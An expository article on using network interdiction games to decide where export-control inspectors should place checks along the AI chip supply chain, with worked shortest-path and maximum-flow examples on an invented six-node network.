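# Interdiction game models for choosing where to monitor the AI compute supply chain

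## What is an interdiction game, and what is there to monitor in the AI compute supply chain?

An interdiction game is a mathematical model of a contest over a network. One side spends a limited budget on checks at chosen points, and the other side then picks the best way through what is left. Analysts built the first models of this kind in the 1950s and 1960s to study enemy railways, and later analysts applied them to drug smuggling. The network here supplies computing power, or compute, for artificial intelligence (AI), and runs from chip factories through server makers and traders to data centres and the customers who rent time on their machines.

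The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Enforcing those restrictions means monitoring a trade that crosses many borders and passes through many firms. The responsible agency has a small budget, so it has to choose where to look. An interdiction game helps with that choice because it assumes smugglers will react to what the agency chooses.

### The common structure

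In a supply network, a node is a party or place, such as a factory or a reseller, and an arc is a link along which chips or computing time pass from one node to the next. A route is a chain of arcs from the source of the chips to the restricted user, the party the rules bar from having them. A cut is a set of arcs whose removal separates the source from the restricted user. Every route uses at least one arc in every cut, so an inspector who could close a whole cut would block every route.

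The inspector (the "interdictor" or "leader" in the technical literature) places the checks. The evader, or "follower", seeks restricted compute, by smuggling or otherwise. A check is any monitoring or enforcement action that raises the evader's cost, lowers the amount that can pass, or adds a chance of detection.

The mathematics has two layers. Let xₖ equal 1 if the inspector places a check on arc k and 0 if not, let rₖ be the price of that check, and let R be the budget. The inspector may choose any plan x for which the prices add up to no more than R. Once the plan is in place, the evader chooses a response y to make some quantity f(x, y) as large as possible. The inspector's problem is then

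min over x [ max over y f(x, y) ], subject to Σ rₖxₖ ≤ R.

The inner part of the expression gives the evader's best reply to each plan within budget, and the outer part selects the plan whose best reply does the least damage. This is a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits first and a follower responds. That order of moves suits export enforcement fairly well, since governments publish their rules and smugglers can read them.

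The models differ mostly in the quantity that the inspector and the evader contest. It may be the cost of the evader's cheapest route (in which case the min and the max change places), the largest amount the evader can move, or the evader's chance of getting past checks that the inspector places at random.

*Computational Methods for Deterministic and Stochastic Network Interdiction Problems* (Cormican, 1995) gives a small example in which cocaine travels from Colombia to Miami by two routes. The route through Nicaragua can carry 10 kg a month and the one through Jamaica and Nassau can carry 20 kg, so 30 kg arrives each month if nobody interferes. If police can close only one leg, they should close one on the Jamaica route, which leaves the traffickers with the 10 kg they can send through Nicaragua. But if stopping the Nicaragua route costs $1 million and stopping the Jamaica route costs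 $3 million, police with $2 million can afford to stop only the Nicaragua route, and 20 kg still gets through.

In Cormican's model, the traffickers know at once which leg the police have closed. This is a strong assumption, and Cormican declines to call the approach game-theoretic, reserving that term for contests in which each side weighs the probabilities of the other's moves. Gupta, Marathe and Vullikanti (2026), in *Robust Network Flow Interdiction Problems with Applications to Counter-Narcotics*, use the term more loosely, describing interdiction problems in general as two-person leader-follower games. The assumption about what the evader knows matters more than the label. In *Two-Person Zero-Sum Games for Network Interdiction*, the evader does not know which arc the inspector is watching, and both sides do best by choosing at random with carefully set probabilities.

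The older models fit chips badly in one respect. All the cocaine on a smuggling route is illegal, so police lose nothing by closing the route. But a server maker sells largely to lawful buyers, and closing that arc would stop trade that the rules permit. A check there has to filter or record shipments instead, which will let some illicit traffic through and place some burden on honest firms.

### Where the models came from

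In the oldest example, Harris and Ross studied in 1955 how to cut all rail traffic from the Soviet Union into eastern Europe with the least effort. Royset and Wood (2007), in *Solving the Bi-Objective Maximum-Flow Network-Interdiction Problem*, count this study among the earliest applications of network flow theory. Wollmer (1963), in *Some Methods for Determining the Most Vital Link in a Railway Network*, written for the RAND Corporation, then looked for the single best link to attack. The answer depended on whether the enemy was short of trains, a distinction that already separated models of quantity from models of cost. If the enemy has unlimited trains, the attacker should hit the link whose loss most reduces the number that can run, but if trains are scarce, the better target is the link whose loss forces them onto the longest routes.

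A year later, *Removing Arcs from a Network* (Wollmer, 1964) extended the quantity version to several arcs at once and described a peacetime use, finding the roads whose closure by repairs or accidents would hurt traffic most. More work followed during the Vietnam War, most of it tied to one application. According to Cormican, Steinrauf (1991) and Wood (1993) developed the general version by writing the problem as an integer program, a standard form that ordinary optimisation software can solve and that adapts easily to new settings. Drug routes through Latin America and the Caribbean motivated much of the work in those years. Later work on nuclear smuggling considered which border crossings should get radiation detectors. *A survey of network interdiction models and algorithms* (Smith and Song, 2020) covers more recent work on incomplete information and on games that unfold over time.

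Wood also proved that the basic problem is NP-complete, which means no known method is fast on every large network. This matters little for chips, because Cormican solved a case with 3,200 nodes and 6,280 arcs in 1995, and a useful map of the chip trade would probably be smaller.

### Export licences and the Bureau of Industry and Security

In the American case, the inspector is mainly the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department. BIS administers and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which control exports of dual-use goods, meaning goods with both civil and military uses. An export licence is the government's permission to send a controlled item abroad. It covers particular parties, quantities and destinations, and the exporter's papers include a statement of who will use the goods and for what. If a shipment meets set conditions, the exporter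 can use a licence exception instead of applying for an individual licence. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations subject to specific licence requirements.

US export rules cover AI chips above certain performance thresholds. The rules still apply after the first sale, including to re-exports from one foreign country to another and transfers within a country, so a reseller abroad who passes chips to a forbidden buyer breaks US law. Moving legally sold chips to a buyer or place that the rules forbid is called diversion. BIS can fine foreign offenders on its own authority, while criminal cases go to the Justice Department and may require extradition.

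Someone has to check that chips go only where they are licensed to go. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that export controls assume officials can verify the user and the use after the sale, detect diversion through third countries, and keep restricted parties from getting equivalent compute through the cloud. The controls themselves provide none of these abilities. Funding is also short. The Trump administration asked for $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, judge that even this sum would leave a gap.

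### What an inspector could observe, stage by stage

**The foundry.** Firms such as Nvidia design AI chips and pay a foundry, a contract manufacturer, to make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips. AI chip production depends on fewer than 20 fabrication plants, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). An inspector with access to a foundry's records could see how many wafers it processed, to which design and for which customer, but would find it harder to see whether that customer was acting for somebody else. BIS already requires chip fabricators to file quarterly reports with identity information on certain customers that design chips.

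**Packaging and testing.** A frontier AI processor needs high-bandwidth memory mounted close beside it, and advanced packaging joins the two. TSMC also dominates this step, while only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the memory. An inspector could compare the processors and memory going in with the working chips coming out, and could start a register of individual chips. Each advanced AI chip carries a unique cryptographic key, which inspectors can later use to verify its identity. Koopmanschap and Barten's proposed regime would track every chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to its installation in a monitored facility. BIS has no central register of chips. This weakens later checks, because inspectors at a data centre need a list of the chips that should be there to confirm that the right ones are present.

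**The server maker.** Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE build chips into servers. Some buyers deal with them and others directly with Nvidia. Their order books show who bought what, and exporting a server from the United States produces an invoice, a transport document, and an electronic filing that BIS and the customs service can both read. An inspector can compare these with the licence and the warehouse records at the destination. However, Avellar and Grunewald rate document checks low in effectiveness. Forgers can produce convincing papers, and a company can hide its owners, so the checks work mainly against evaders of low to moderate skill.

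**The reseller.** Much of the trade passes through distributors, only a few of which are large (TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics), and then through many small resellers around the world. An inspector can check company registers for links to listed organisations, or look for orders out of proportion to the buyer's business. BIS expects exporters to notice such warning signs and forbids them from avoiding inconvenient facts. But Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for what a reseller does later unless they knew what it was planning, and an inspector may need a foreign government's help to read a foreign reseller's books.

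Goods are also hard to monitor in transit. Harithas's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* divides smuggling into procurement, evasion of customs controls, exit from a port and transshipment, and proposes that approved logistics firms report shipments that don't arrive on time. Electronic location checks don't work during shipping because a chip in a crate cannot respond to a signal.

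An inspector has more ways to check on a chip once it is running in a data centre. One is to send the chip a message from a server at a known location and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the servers, which is cheap for the chip trade. They also discuss requiring an owner to send a randomly chosen chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours.

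They rate in-person inspection as highly effective, but it is expensive, and a determined evader can stage what the inspector sees. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. The alleged scheme used dummy servers with labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment that was already gone.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect only facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents (one H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip). Smaller sites are hard to tell from ordinary buildings. They also report that chips are easier to trace to an owner than to a location. Using public information, the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but matched only 15%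 of the total to particular facilities. Epoch AI was looking only for large sites, so a government with permits and informants should do better.

**The cloud customer.** A customer can use chips in a foreign data centre over a network without ever possessing them. This remote access leaves no customs record because no goods move. The cloud operator has records of who opened the account, who pays, and how much capacity the customer received. An inspector could audit those records or compare a customer's declared purpose with its known line of business. Avellar and Grunewald discuss such comparisons for cloud operators as a future possibility if the export regulations come to cover cloud access.

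The number of places to watch grows at nearly every step down this chain. Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that tracking new production is considerably easier than tracking chips that firms have already sold. That is a good reason to keep records at the foundry and the packaging plant, but a weaker reason to put every check there. A foundry inspector can count all the chips and still not know which ones will be diverted, because in most cases the diversion has not happened yet. Evidence of wrongdoing builds up downstream, where there are far more sites to inspect.

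### The state of applied work, and an example network

An interdiction model could weigh these considerations against each other, but nobody appears to have published one for the AI compute supply chain. The nearest game-theoretic work, *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2022), is more abstract. It models regulators and AI firms as leader and follower in a Stackelberg game, where firms seek profit and regulators try to limit risk without stifling innovation. The model has no supply network, so regulators cannot use it to choose between checkpoints. Harithas maps the smuggling pipeline, and Avellar and Grunewald rate ten kinds of verification, but neither work calculates how an evader would reroute around a given set of checks. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists mapping the supply chain to find the best point to intervene as an unsolved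 problem.

Lack of data may be the main obstacle, as it is for drug trafficking. Gupta and colleagues started from a published map of Central American trafficking with 156 nodes and 1,006 arcs. They had traffic estimates for only 22 regions and no capacities, so they had to generate many plausible networks that fitted the data they had.

For chips, an invented network can at least show how the models work and where their recommendations differ. The network below has six nodes. The chip source represents the foundry, packaging and testing. It supplies a server maker, which supplies a reseller and a cloud operator, either of which can serve the restricted user. A front company also poses as an ordinary chip designer, orders chips from the foundry and passes them to the restricted user.

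| Arc | What passes along it | What a check there might be |
|---|---|---|
| Chip source → server maker | Chips, sold openly | Recording the identity of each chip sold |
| Server maker → reseller | Servers | Comparing export papers with the licence; researching the reseller's owners |
| Server maker → cloud operator | Servers | Inspecting the data centre or testing the chips' location |
| Reseller → restricted user | Diverted servers | Searching cargo; demanding the return of a chip at short notice |
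| Cloud operator → restricted user | Computing time | Verifying customers' identities; auditing the capacity they rent |
| Chip source → front company | Chips, made to order | Investigating who stands behind a foundry order |
| Front company → restricted user | Diverted chips | Tracing deliveries after they leave the foundry |

The evader can go through the reseller, the cloud operator or the front company. The arc from the chip source to the server maker lies on the first two routes, so it seems a natural place for a check, but it also carries all the lawful trade. No single arc lies on all three routes. The smallest cut has two arcs, the one into the server maker and either of the two on the front company's route. An inspector who can make only one check therefore leaves at least one route open, and the best place for that check depends on what each route costs the evader and how much it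 can carry.

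## Which checks make the cheapest evasion route most expensive?

If every route can carry as much as the evader wants to send, the evader takes the cheapest one. The inspector should therefore place checks so that the cheapest route costs as much as possible. Operations researchers call this shortest-path interdiction, because cost adds up along a route as distance does. *Shortest‐Path Network Interdiction* (Israeli and Wood, 2002) sets out the standard model and two fast ways of solving it.

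### The model

Each arc k costs the evader cₖ to use. A check there adds dₖ to that cost and uses rₖ units of the inspector's resources, and the inspector has r₀ units to spend (the R of the general formula). As before, xₖ is 1 if the inspector checks arc k and 0 if not. The evader's route is a second list of ones and zeros, in which yₖ is 1 if the route uses arc k. The inspector's problem is

max over x [ min over y Σ (cₖ + dₖxₖ) yₖ ], subject to Σ rₖxₖ ≤ r₀,

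where the arcs with yₖ = 1 must form an unbroken route from the source to the restricted user. A very large dₖ amounts to closing the arc. A modest dₖ usually suits chips better, since a smuggler who runs into a document check can pay for better forgeries.

In the example network, the reseller route costs 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, the cloud route 1 + 3 + 4 = 8, and the front-company route 4 + 5 = 9. The first two routes start with the same arc, from the chip source to the server maker, which costs 1. A check adds 4 to the cost of using any arc. Each check costs inspectors 1 unit on most arcs but 3 units on the shared arc, where they would also have to deal with all the lawful trade. These figures, like the network, are invented.

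With one unit, the inspector should check one of the reseller route's two arcs. This adds 4 to the arc's cost and raises the route's cost from 6 to 10, so the evader switches to the cloud operator, which costs 8. The evader's cost therefore rises by only 2. Checking any other arc would leave the reseller route available at 6, so the evader's cost would not change.

With three units, the inspector could buy the check on the shared arc. This raises the cost of the reseller route to 10 and the cloud route to 12, but the front company route still costs 9. Buying one cheap check on each route is better, because the routes then cost 10, 12 and 13, and the evader has to pay at least 10 instead of 9.

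| Budget | Best plan (none uses the shared arc) | Evader's cheapest cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No checks | 6 |
| 1 | One check on the reseller route | 8 |
| 2 | One each on the reseller and cloud routes | 9 |
| 3 | One on each route | 10 |
| 4 | Two on the reseller route, one on each of the others | 12 |
| 5 | Two each on the reseller and cloud routes, one on the front-company route | 13 |

### Turning two problems into one

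Trying every plan works for seven arcs but not for hundreds. Ordinary optimisation software can't handle the formula as written either, because it contains a minimisation inside a maximisation. Israeli and Wood get around this by replacing the evader's problem with its dual, a second problem built from the same data whose maximum equals the first problem's minimum.

For a cheapest route, the dual is easy to picture. Give every node i a number πᵢ, starting with 0 at the source, and let the numbers rise along an arc by no more than that arc's current cost:

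πⱼ − πᵢ ≤ cᵢⱼ + dᵢⱼxᵢⱼ for every arc from i to j.

Adding these inequalities along any route shows that the restricted user's number, πₜ, cannot exceed the cost of that route, so it cannot exceed the cost of the cheapest one. It can equal that cost, because setting each node's number to the least cost of reaching it satisfies all the inequalities. The largest possible πₜ is therefore the cost of the evader's cheapest route. In the example with no checks, the numbers are 1 for the server maker, 3 for the reseller, and 4 each for the cloud operator and the front company. The user's number can be at most the smallest of 3 + 3, 4 + 4 and 4 + 5, so its largest value is 6.

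The inspector was already maximising over x, and the evader's problem has now become a maximisation over π. The two merge:

max over x and π of πₜ, subject to the inequalities above, πₛ = 0 at the source s, and Σ rₖxₖ ≤ r₀.

This is a single program, called mixed-integer because each x must be 0 or 1 while each π can be any number. The example needs seven yes-or-no variables, one inequality for each arc, and one more for the budget.

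Solvers usually start by allowing fractions of a check, which gives an over-optimistic answer, and then work towards whole checks. In the three-unit example, fractional checks could raise the cost of all three routes to about 11.7, while the best plan with whole checks gives 10. The gap can be much larger when the added cost dₖ is huge, because a small fraction of it is enough to deter the evader from an arc, so the solver can seem to block many arcs with one check. But if dₖ is too small to represent closure, the evader in the model may still use a closed arc. Croella, Furini and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *An Effective MILP Formulation for the Multiple-Pairs Shortest-Path Interdiction Problem* when they set every dₖ to the cost of the most expensive arc, and the program returned a suboptimal plan on one test network.

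### Alternating between plan and reply

Israeli and Wood found that they could often solve the problem much faster by splitting it into two easier problems and alternating between them. Their method is a form of Benders decomposition, a general technique for large optimisation problems.

1. Start with any affordable plan, such as no checks at all, and find the evader's cheapest route. This is a standard shortest-path calculation, which a computer does almost instantly.
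2. Add that route to a list.
3. Find the affordable plan that makes the cheapest route on the list as expensive as possible. The resulting cost is a ceiling on what the inspector can achieve, because the evader may have cheaper routes that are not on the list yet.
4. Find the evader's true best reply to this plan. Its cost is a floor, since the inspector could adopt the plan and be sure of making the evader pay that much.
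5. Stop if the highest floor so far has reached the ceiling. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Step 3 is the "master problem". In symbols, it maximises a number z subject to the budget and to z ≤ Σ (cₖ + dₖxₖ) ŷₖ for each listed route ŷ. With three units to spend, the example takes four rounds:

| Round | Plan | Ceiling | Evader's best reply | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No checks | None yet | Reseller | 6 |
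| 2 | Both of the reseller route's own arcs | 14 | Cloud operator | 8 |
| 3 | The same two arcs and one cloud arc | 12 | Front company | 9 |
| 4 | One arc on each route | 10 | Reseller | 10 |

In round 2, the list contains only the reseller route, so the master problem puts all useful spending there and predicts an evasion cost of 14. That prediction is too high, because the evader can switch to a cheaper route that isn't on the list yet. By round 4 the floor and the ceiling are both 10, which proves that no plan within the budget can raise the evader's cost above 10. The method ends up listing all three routes in this small network, but a large network can have an enormous number of routes, most of which never need to be listed.

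Israeli and Wood sped this up with extra rules they call supervalid inequalities. The simplest one requires a new plan to put at least one check on the route the evader chose in its latest reply. Without such a check, the evader could take the same route again and pay no more than before, so the new plan could not beat the floor. These rules may exclude good plans, but they exclude all the best ones only if the solver has already found one of them.

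Their second algorithm is for checks that close arcs completely. To make the evader's cheapest route cost at least z, the inspector only has to close every route that costs less than z. The master problem therefore doesn't need route costs, and solving it means finding a plan within budget that closes at least one arc on every listed route. When no such plan is left, the best one found so far is optimal. Smith and Song count both the dual method and this kind of step-by-step route listing among the most common ways to solve interdiction problems.

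### How hard the problem is

If every check closes its arc and costs one unit, the task is to find the k arcs whose loss makes the cheapest route most expensive, known as the k most vital arcs. *The two player shortest path network interdiction problem* (Busam, Schäfer and Ruzika, 2020) traces this problem to a 1989 paper by Malik, Mittal and Gupta. Wollmer's railway attacker was already solving it for k = 1 when looking for the link whose loss would send scarce trains the longest way round. A computer can solve that case by testing one arc at a time. In the example, the most vital arc is the shared one, because closing it leaves only the front-company route, which costs 9. Larger values of k are harder because the best pair of arcs may not include the best single arc.

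The general problem is NP-complete, like its maximum-flow relative. Busam and colleagues note that this holds even for series-parallel networks like the example, which consist of pieces joined end to end or side by side. They also give a method for such networks that is fast as long as the budget and the arc costs are modest whole numbers. It starts from single arcs, records the best result for each possible amount of spending, and then combines pieces by trying each way of dividing the money between them. This works because costs add where two pieces join end to end, and the evader takes the cheaper piece where they lie side by side. Their version has two evaders with different costs on the same arcs, which would suit, say, a state-backed buyer and a small trader who face different prices.

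Lee proved in *Improved Hardness for Cut, Interdiction, and Firefighter Problems* that, if the well-known Unique Games Conjecture is true, no fast method can guarantee even a plan within a fixed factor of the best one, however large the factor.

These are worst-case results, and ordinary cases are much easier to solve. Croella and colleagues generated 40 grid networks of the kind Israeli and Wood used and solved every one. On grids of 12 by 12 nodes with ten arcs to close, the second Israeli-Wood algorithm took about 7 seconds and the single program about 6 minutes. In *Exact Anchoring and a Dualization-Based Matheuristic for Bi-Level Dual-Defense Network Interdiction*, Yeh (2026) used free software on a related model and found provably best plans for all 18 smaller test grids, 17 of them in under ten seconds. On larger grids, of up to 15 by 30 nodes, the same software produced good plans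 but did not prove they were the best.

The ranking of methods changes if the inspector wants to raise the combined costs of many evaders, each with its own starting point and destination. Croella and colleagues tested the extreme case, with a separate trip between every pair of nodes. The single program solved 116 of 124 networks within half an hour after they worked out a suitable dₖ for each arc and starting point, while the route-listing algorithm solved 13. A map of the chip trade might have only a handful of destinations, in which case either method should work.

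### When an upstream chokepoint is worth its price

The check on the shared arc raises the evader's cost on two routes at once, but it costs 3 units, and two checks further down have the same effect for a total of 2. The shared check would break even with them at 2 units. At 1 unit, it would be the best single purchase, raising the cost of the evader's cheapest route to 9 rather than 8.

That comparison depends heavily on how many routes pass through the chokepoint. Suppose two more resellers open, with the same costs as the first, and the shared check still costs 3. Three cheap checks can now cover all three resellers, but the evader can still use the cloud route for 8. The shared check raises the cost of the cheapest route to 9. With twenty resellers, three cheap checks don't raise the evader's lowest cost at all, because the evader can use one of the seventeen unchecked resellers for 6.

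The real trade looks more like the version with twenty resellers, which favours checks near the factory. Upstream steps are also hard to avoid. Koopmanschap and Barten report that TSMC's advanced packaging has no current alternative of comparable scale or yield, so an evader who wants frontier chips can't easily go elsewhere for that step. In the example, though, the front-company route avoids the shared arc, which limits what a check there can achieve. However much the inspector spends on checking the server maker, the evader's cost won't exceed 9 until somebody also investigates the foundry's customers.

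An upstream check may also add less to the evader's cost, since it comes before any diversion has happened. If the shared check added 2 instead of 4, it would raise the cheapest cost in the original example only to 8, no better than one check on the reseller route, even if both checks had the same price. For example, a register of chip identities adds almost nothing to the smuggler's cost when the chip leaves the factory, and raises it significantly only if someone later asks to see the chip. The basic model gives each arc a fixed dₖ, so it can't represent how one check's effect depends on another.

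### What "cost" means for chips

The model uses one number for each arc, which has to combine the smuggler's payments, delays and legal risk. Payments include a middleman's fee or the price of forged papers. Delay matters because a server does no work while it spends three months in a warehouse in a third country. An analyst can count legal risk as the chance of being caught multiplied by the loss that would follow. An analyst who cares only about the chance of getting through can instead use logarithms to turn detection probabilities into arc lengths.

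Legal risk is probably the hardest of these to give a monetary value. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for authorising chips over mobile networks, describes a case in which US prosecutors charged two people in August 2025 with shipping Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia. The alleged exports had begun in October 2022. A smuggler who expects nearly three years of profit before any criminal charge may give little weight to the threat of prison. The risk also falls mainly on the people who move the chips, and it affects buyers in China only through the prices those people charge.

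Black-market prices are an imperfect measure of route cost because a markup includes the seller's profit as well as the cost of evasion, and it rises with demand. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports markups of five to six times US prices. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) links a jump in prices to stricter enforcement and a customs freeze, as the model would predict. But *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (TechNews, 2026), relaying the *Financial Times*, reports that Chinese firms' demand stayed strong while prices more than doubled. Enforcement probably raised the cost of smuggling, but we can't infer by how much from the price alone.

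Strong demand at double the price also points to the main weakness of cost as a goal, which is that a buyer stops only when the cheapest route costs more than the chips are worth to it. If the evader in the example will pay up to 12, the inspector can spend 4 units without stopping any purchases. The fifth unit raises the cost of the cheapest route to 13 and ends the trade. An inspector who knew the buyer's limit would do better to look for the cheapest set of checks that pushes every route above it, which mathematicians call the blocker version of the problem. For a government-backed laboratory that regards frontier chips as essential, the limit may be far higher than any cost that checks can impose.

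Raising the cost of evasion can still limit how many chips a buyer with a fixed budget gets, but the effect is smaller when the chips themselves are expensive. If the route costs in the example were the whole price of a chip, going from 6 to 10 would cut the number bought by 40%. But the evader also has to pay for the chip itself. If that costs another 20, the total rises from 26 to 30, and the same budget buys only about 13% fewer chips.

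Smugglers respond to enforcement by changing routes, as the model assumes. TechSpot's *Nvidia chip smugglers are now buying in Europe and routing through Hong Kong* describes sellers who began redirecting shipments through Europe in late 2025. But the model leaves out how much the new route can carry. It treats a trader who can supply ten servers a year the same as one who can supply thousands. A rich buyer that needs thousands of servers would buy from both the cheap trader and the expensive one, and raising the cheap trader's price would hardly change how much compute the buyer received.

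## Which checks most reduce the compute that gets through?

If a buyer uses every route at once, the inspector can limit the buyer only by reducing the total compute that the routes can carry together. This problem is called maximum-flow interdiction, and Wollmer studied it on railways.

Each arc k now has a capacity uₖ, the most that can pass along it in a year, measured here in thousands of H100-equivalents. In the example network, where the capacities are also invented, the arc from the chip source to the server maker can carry 500. After the server maker, each arc on the reseller route can carry 150 and each arc on the cloud route can carry 200. Each of the two arcs on the front-company route can carry 100. With no checks, the evader can get 150 + 200 + 100 = 450 a year. Only 350 of that passes along the arc to the server maker, which is below its capacity of 500.

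### Maximum flow and minimum cut

The capacity of a cut is the total capacity of its arcs. The arc into the server maker and the arc into the front company form a cut with a capacity of 600. The arcs into the reseller, the cloud operator and the front company form another, with a capacity of 450. The cut with the fewest arcs therefore does not have the least capacity.

The max-flow min-cut theorem, which Ford and Fulkerson published in 1956, states that the largest possible flow equals the capacity of the smallest cut. Half of the proof is that no flow can exceed the capacity of any cut, because everything that reaches the user has to cross every cut.

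The other half of the proof starts with the largest possible flow. We mark the source, then every node that the evader could reach from a marked node along an arc with unused capacity. Moving backwards along an arc that carries flow also counts, because the evader could cancel some of that flow and reroute it. If the restricted user were marked, the evader could push more through and the flow would not be the largest, so the user must be unmarked. Every arc from a marked node to an unmarked one must be full, and every arc in the other direction must be empty. The flow therefore equals the capacity of the cut between the two groups, and by the first half of the proof it can't exceed the capacity of any other cut.

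In the example, the server maker gets a mark because its incoming arc has 150 in spare capacity. No other node gets a mark this way, and the full arcs leading out of the two marked nodes have a combined capacity of 450.

### Wood's model

An inspector who closes some arcs changes the capacity of every cut that contains them. Wood's *Deterministic network interdiction* (1993) looks for the cut with the least capacity left after the inspector has spent the budget on it. For a fixed set of checks, the theorem lets the analyst replace the evader's maximum flow with a minimum cut. The inspector and the cut problem are then both minimising, so the two problems merge into one integer program:

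min over α, β and x of Σ uₖβₖ,

subject to αᵢ − αⱼ + βₖ + xₖ ≥ 0 for every arc k from i to j, αₛ = 0, αₜ = 1, and Σ rₖxₖ ≤ R, with every variable equal to 0 or 1.

The α variables define the cut, with α = 0 for nodes on the source's side and α = 1 for nodes on the user's side. As before, xₖ is 1 if the inspector checks arc k, but a check now closes the arc. βₖ is 1 if arc k crosses the cut and stays open. The first constraint only affects arcs that cross from the source's side to the user's side. For these arcs, αᵢ − αⱼ is −1, so either βₖ or xₖ must be 1. The inspector must either use some of the inspection budget to close the arc or count its capacity in the flow that remains.

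With a budget of one unit, the best solution puts the source and the server maker on one side of the cut and every other node on the other. Of the three arcs that cross the cut, it closes the one into the cloud operator and leaves the other two open, so a flow of 150 + 100 = 250 still gets through.

The best cut to attack is not always the smallest. If the check on the shared arc cost 1 unit instead of 3, the inspector should buy it, leaving only the front company's 100. The shared arc belongs to the cut with a capacity of 600, which looked like the worse target before any spending.

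### Why the two models disagree

In the cost model, the first unit went to the reseller route. It would still go there if checks closed arcs completely, so the two models' results differ because they measure different things.

| Route closed with one unit | Evader's cheapest cost | Compute that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 450 |
| Reseller | 8 | 300 |
| Cloud | 6 | 250 |
| Front company | 6 | 350 |

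Which route is better to close depends on how much compute the evader wants. Suppose the route costs are per thousand H100-equivalents, and the evader wants 250 thousand. With the cloud route closed, it gets 150 thousand through the reseller and 100 thousand through the front company, at a total cost of 1,800. With the reseller closed, it gets 200 thousand through the cloud operator and 50 thousand through the front company, at a total cost of 2,050. Closing the reseller also costs the evader more at every smaller quantity. Closing the cloud route hurts the evader more only if it wants more than 250 thousand, because the other two routes can't supply the rest.

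The cost model therefore suits a policy meant to discourage ordinary buyers, such as start-ups and university laboratories, that would give up if evasion became expensive enough. The flow model suits a policy meant to limit the largest project a rich or state-backed developer could run, though its limit excludes whatever the developer can buy from domestic producers. With two units, the inspector would close the reseller and cloud routes under either model, so there is no need to choose between them.

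### Why finding the best checks is hard

Computers can find a maximum flow quickly even on very large networks. Interdiction is just as easy when the inspector's budget covers closing a whole cut. Chestnut and Zenklusen (2018) explain in *Hardness and Approximation for Network Flow Interdiction* that closing the cheapest cut stops all flow, and that an ordinary minimum-cut calculation will find it if the analyst uses interdiction costs in place of capacities. The problem becomes harder when every cut costs more than the budget, because the cheapest cut may then be unrelated to the best plan. The inspector has to compare cuts by the capacity that would remain in each after spending the budget, and the number of cuts grows very fast with the number of nodes. There are 16 ways to divide the example's four intermediate nodes between the two sides of a cut, but more than a trillion ways to divide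 40.

Royset and Wood describe the spending decision within a single cut as a knapsack problem, which involves packing the most value into a limited space. If all checks cost the same, this decision is easy because the inspector can close the largest arcs first. But Wood proved that the whole problem is strongly NP-complete even in that case, meaning it is hard even when all its numbers are small.

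Chestnut and Zenklusen use a construction that shows why the problem is hard. Applied to the chip trade, it has many small resellers who can each deliver one server, and many warehouses that each serve two resellers. Stopping a reseller takes a check at every warehouse it uses. A warehouse needs no check if both of its resellers are left in business, so an inspector who wants to leave as few resellers as possible should spare a small group that has as many warehouses as possible to itself. For certain budgets, the inspector can leave only k resellers in business if every two of them share a warehouse, and not otherwise. Finding such a group is like searching a large social network for k people who all know each other, which is a classic hard problem.

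Approximate methods offer weak guarantees. On a network with n nodes, Chestnut and Zenklusen's method leaves at most 2(n − 1) times the least possible flow, which is ten times for a network the size of the example. Their paper *Interdicting Structured Combinatorial Optimization Problems with {0,1}-Objectives* (2018) generalises a method by Burch and colleagues that produces one of two kinds of plan, and the inspector can't choose which. One kind leaves at most twice the least possible flow. The other does at least as well as the best plan within the budget, but may use up to twice the budget.

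Exact methods do better in practice, although allowing more checks can slow them down a great deal. On a 900-node grid, Cormican's desktop computer found where to place six checks in 39 seconds of solving time, but had not finished with nine after six hours. Cormican got around this by making the evader's reply spread the flow as thinly as possible over the network, which showed the inspector sooner which arcs the evader needed. The problem is also easier on networks that can be drawn on a flat page without arcs crossing, like the one in the example. *Extensions to Network Flow Interdiction on Planar Graphs* (2008) notes that the problem on these networks is only weakly NP-complete when there is one source and one destination, so a fast method exists as long as the numbers are modest.

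### What another unit of budget would buy

An agency often has to plan before it knows its budget, or wants to show a legislature what more money would achieve. Royset and Wood's two-objective version gives the least possible flow for every budget at once. The table shows this trade-off between budget and flow for the example's original prices, and for a variant in which each check costs 2 units on the reseller route's own arcs and 3 on the cloud route's own arcs.

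| Budget | Flow left, original prices | Flow left, variant prices |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 450 | 450 |
| 1 | 250 | 350 |
| 2 | 100 | 300 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

At the original prices, each unit of budget removes less compute than the one before. At the variant prices, the first two units together remove 150 and the third removes 200, because 3 units pay for the check on the shared arc. An agency with 2 units would have a good case for asking for one more.

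Royset and Wood trace most of the curve by giving each unit of budget a value λ, in units of flow, and minimising the remaining flow plus λ times the spending. Each arc in a cut then adds uₖ to this total if it stays open, or λrₖ if the inspector closes it. The inspector picks the smaller, so this is an ordinary minimum-cut problem with capacities min(uₖ, λrₖ). Solving it for different values of λ gives different points on the curve.

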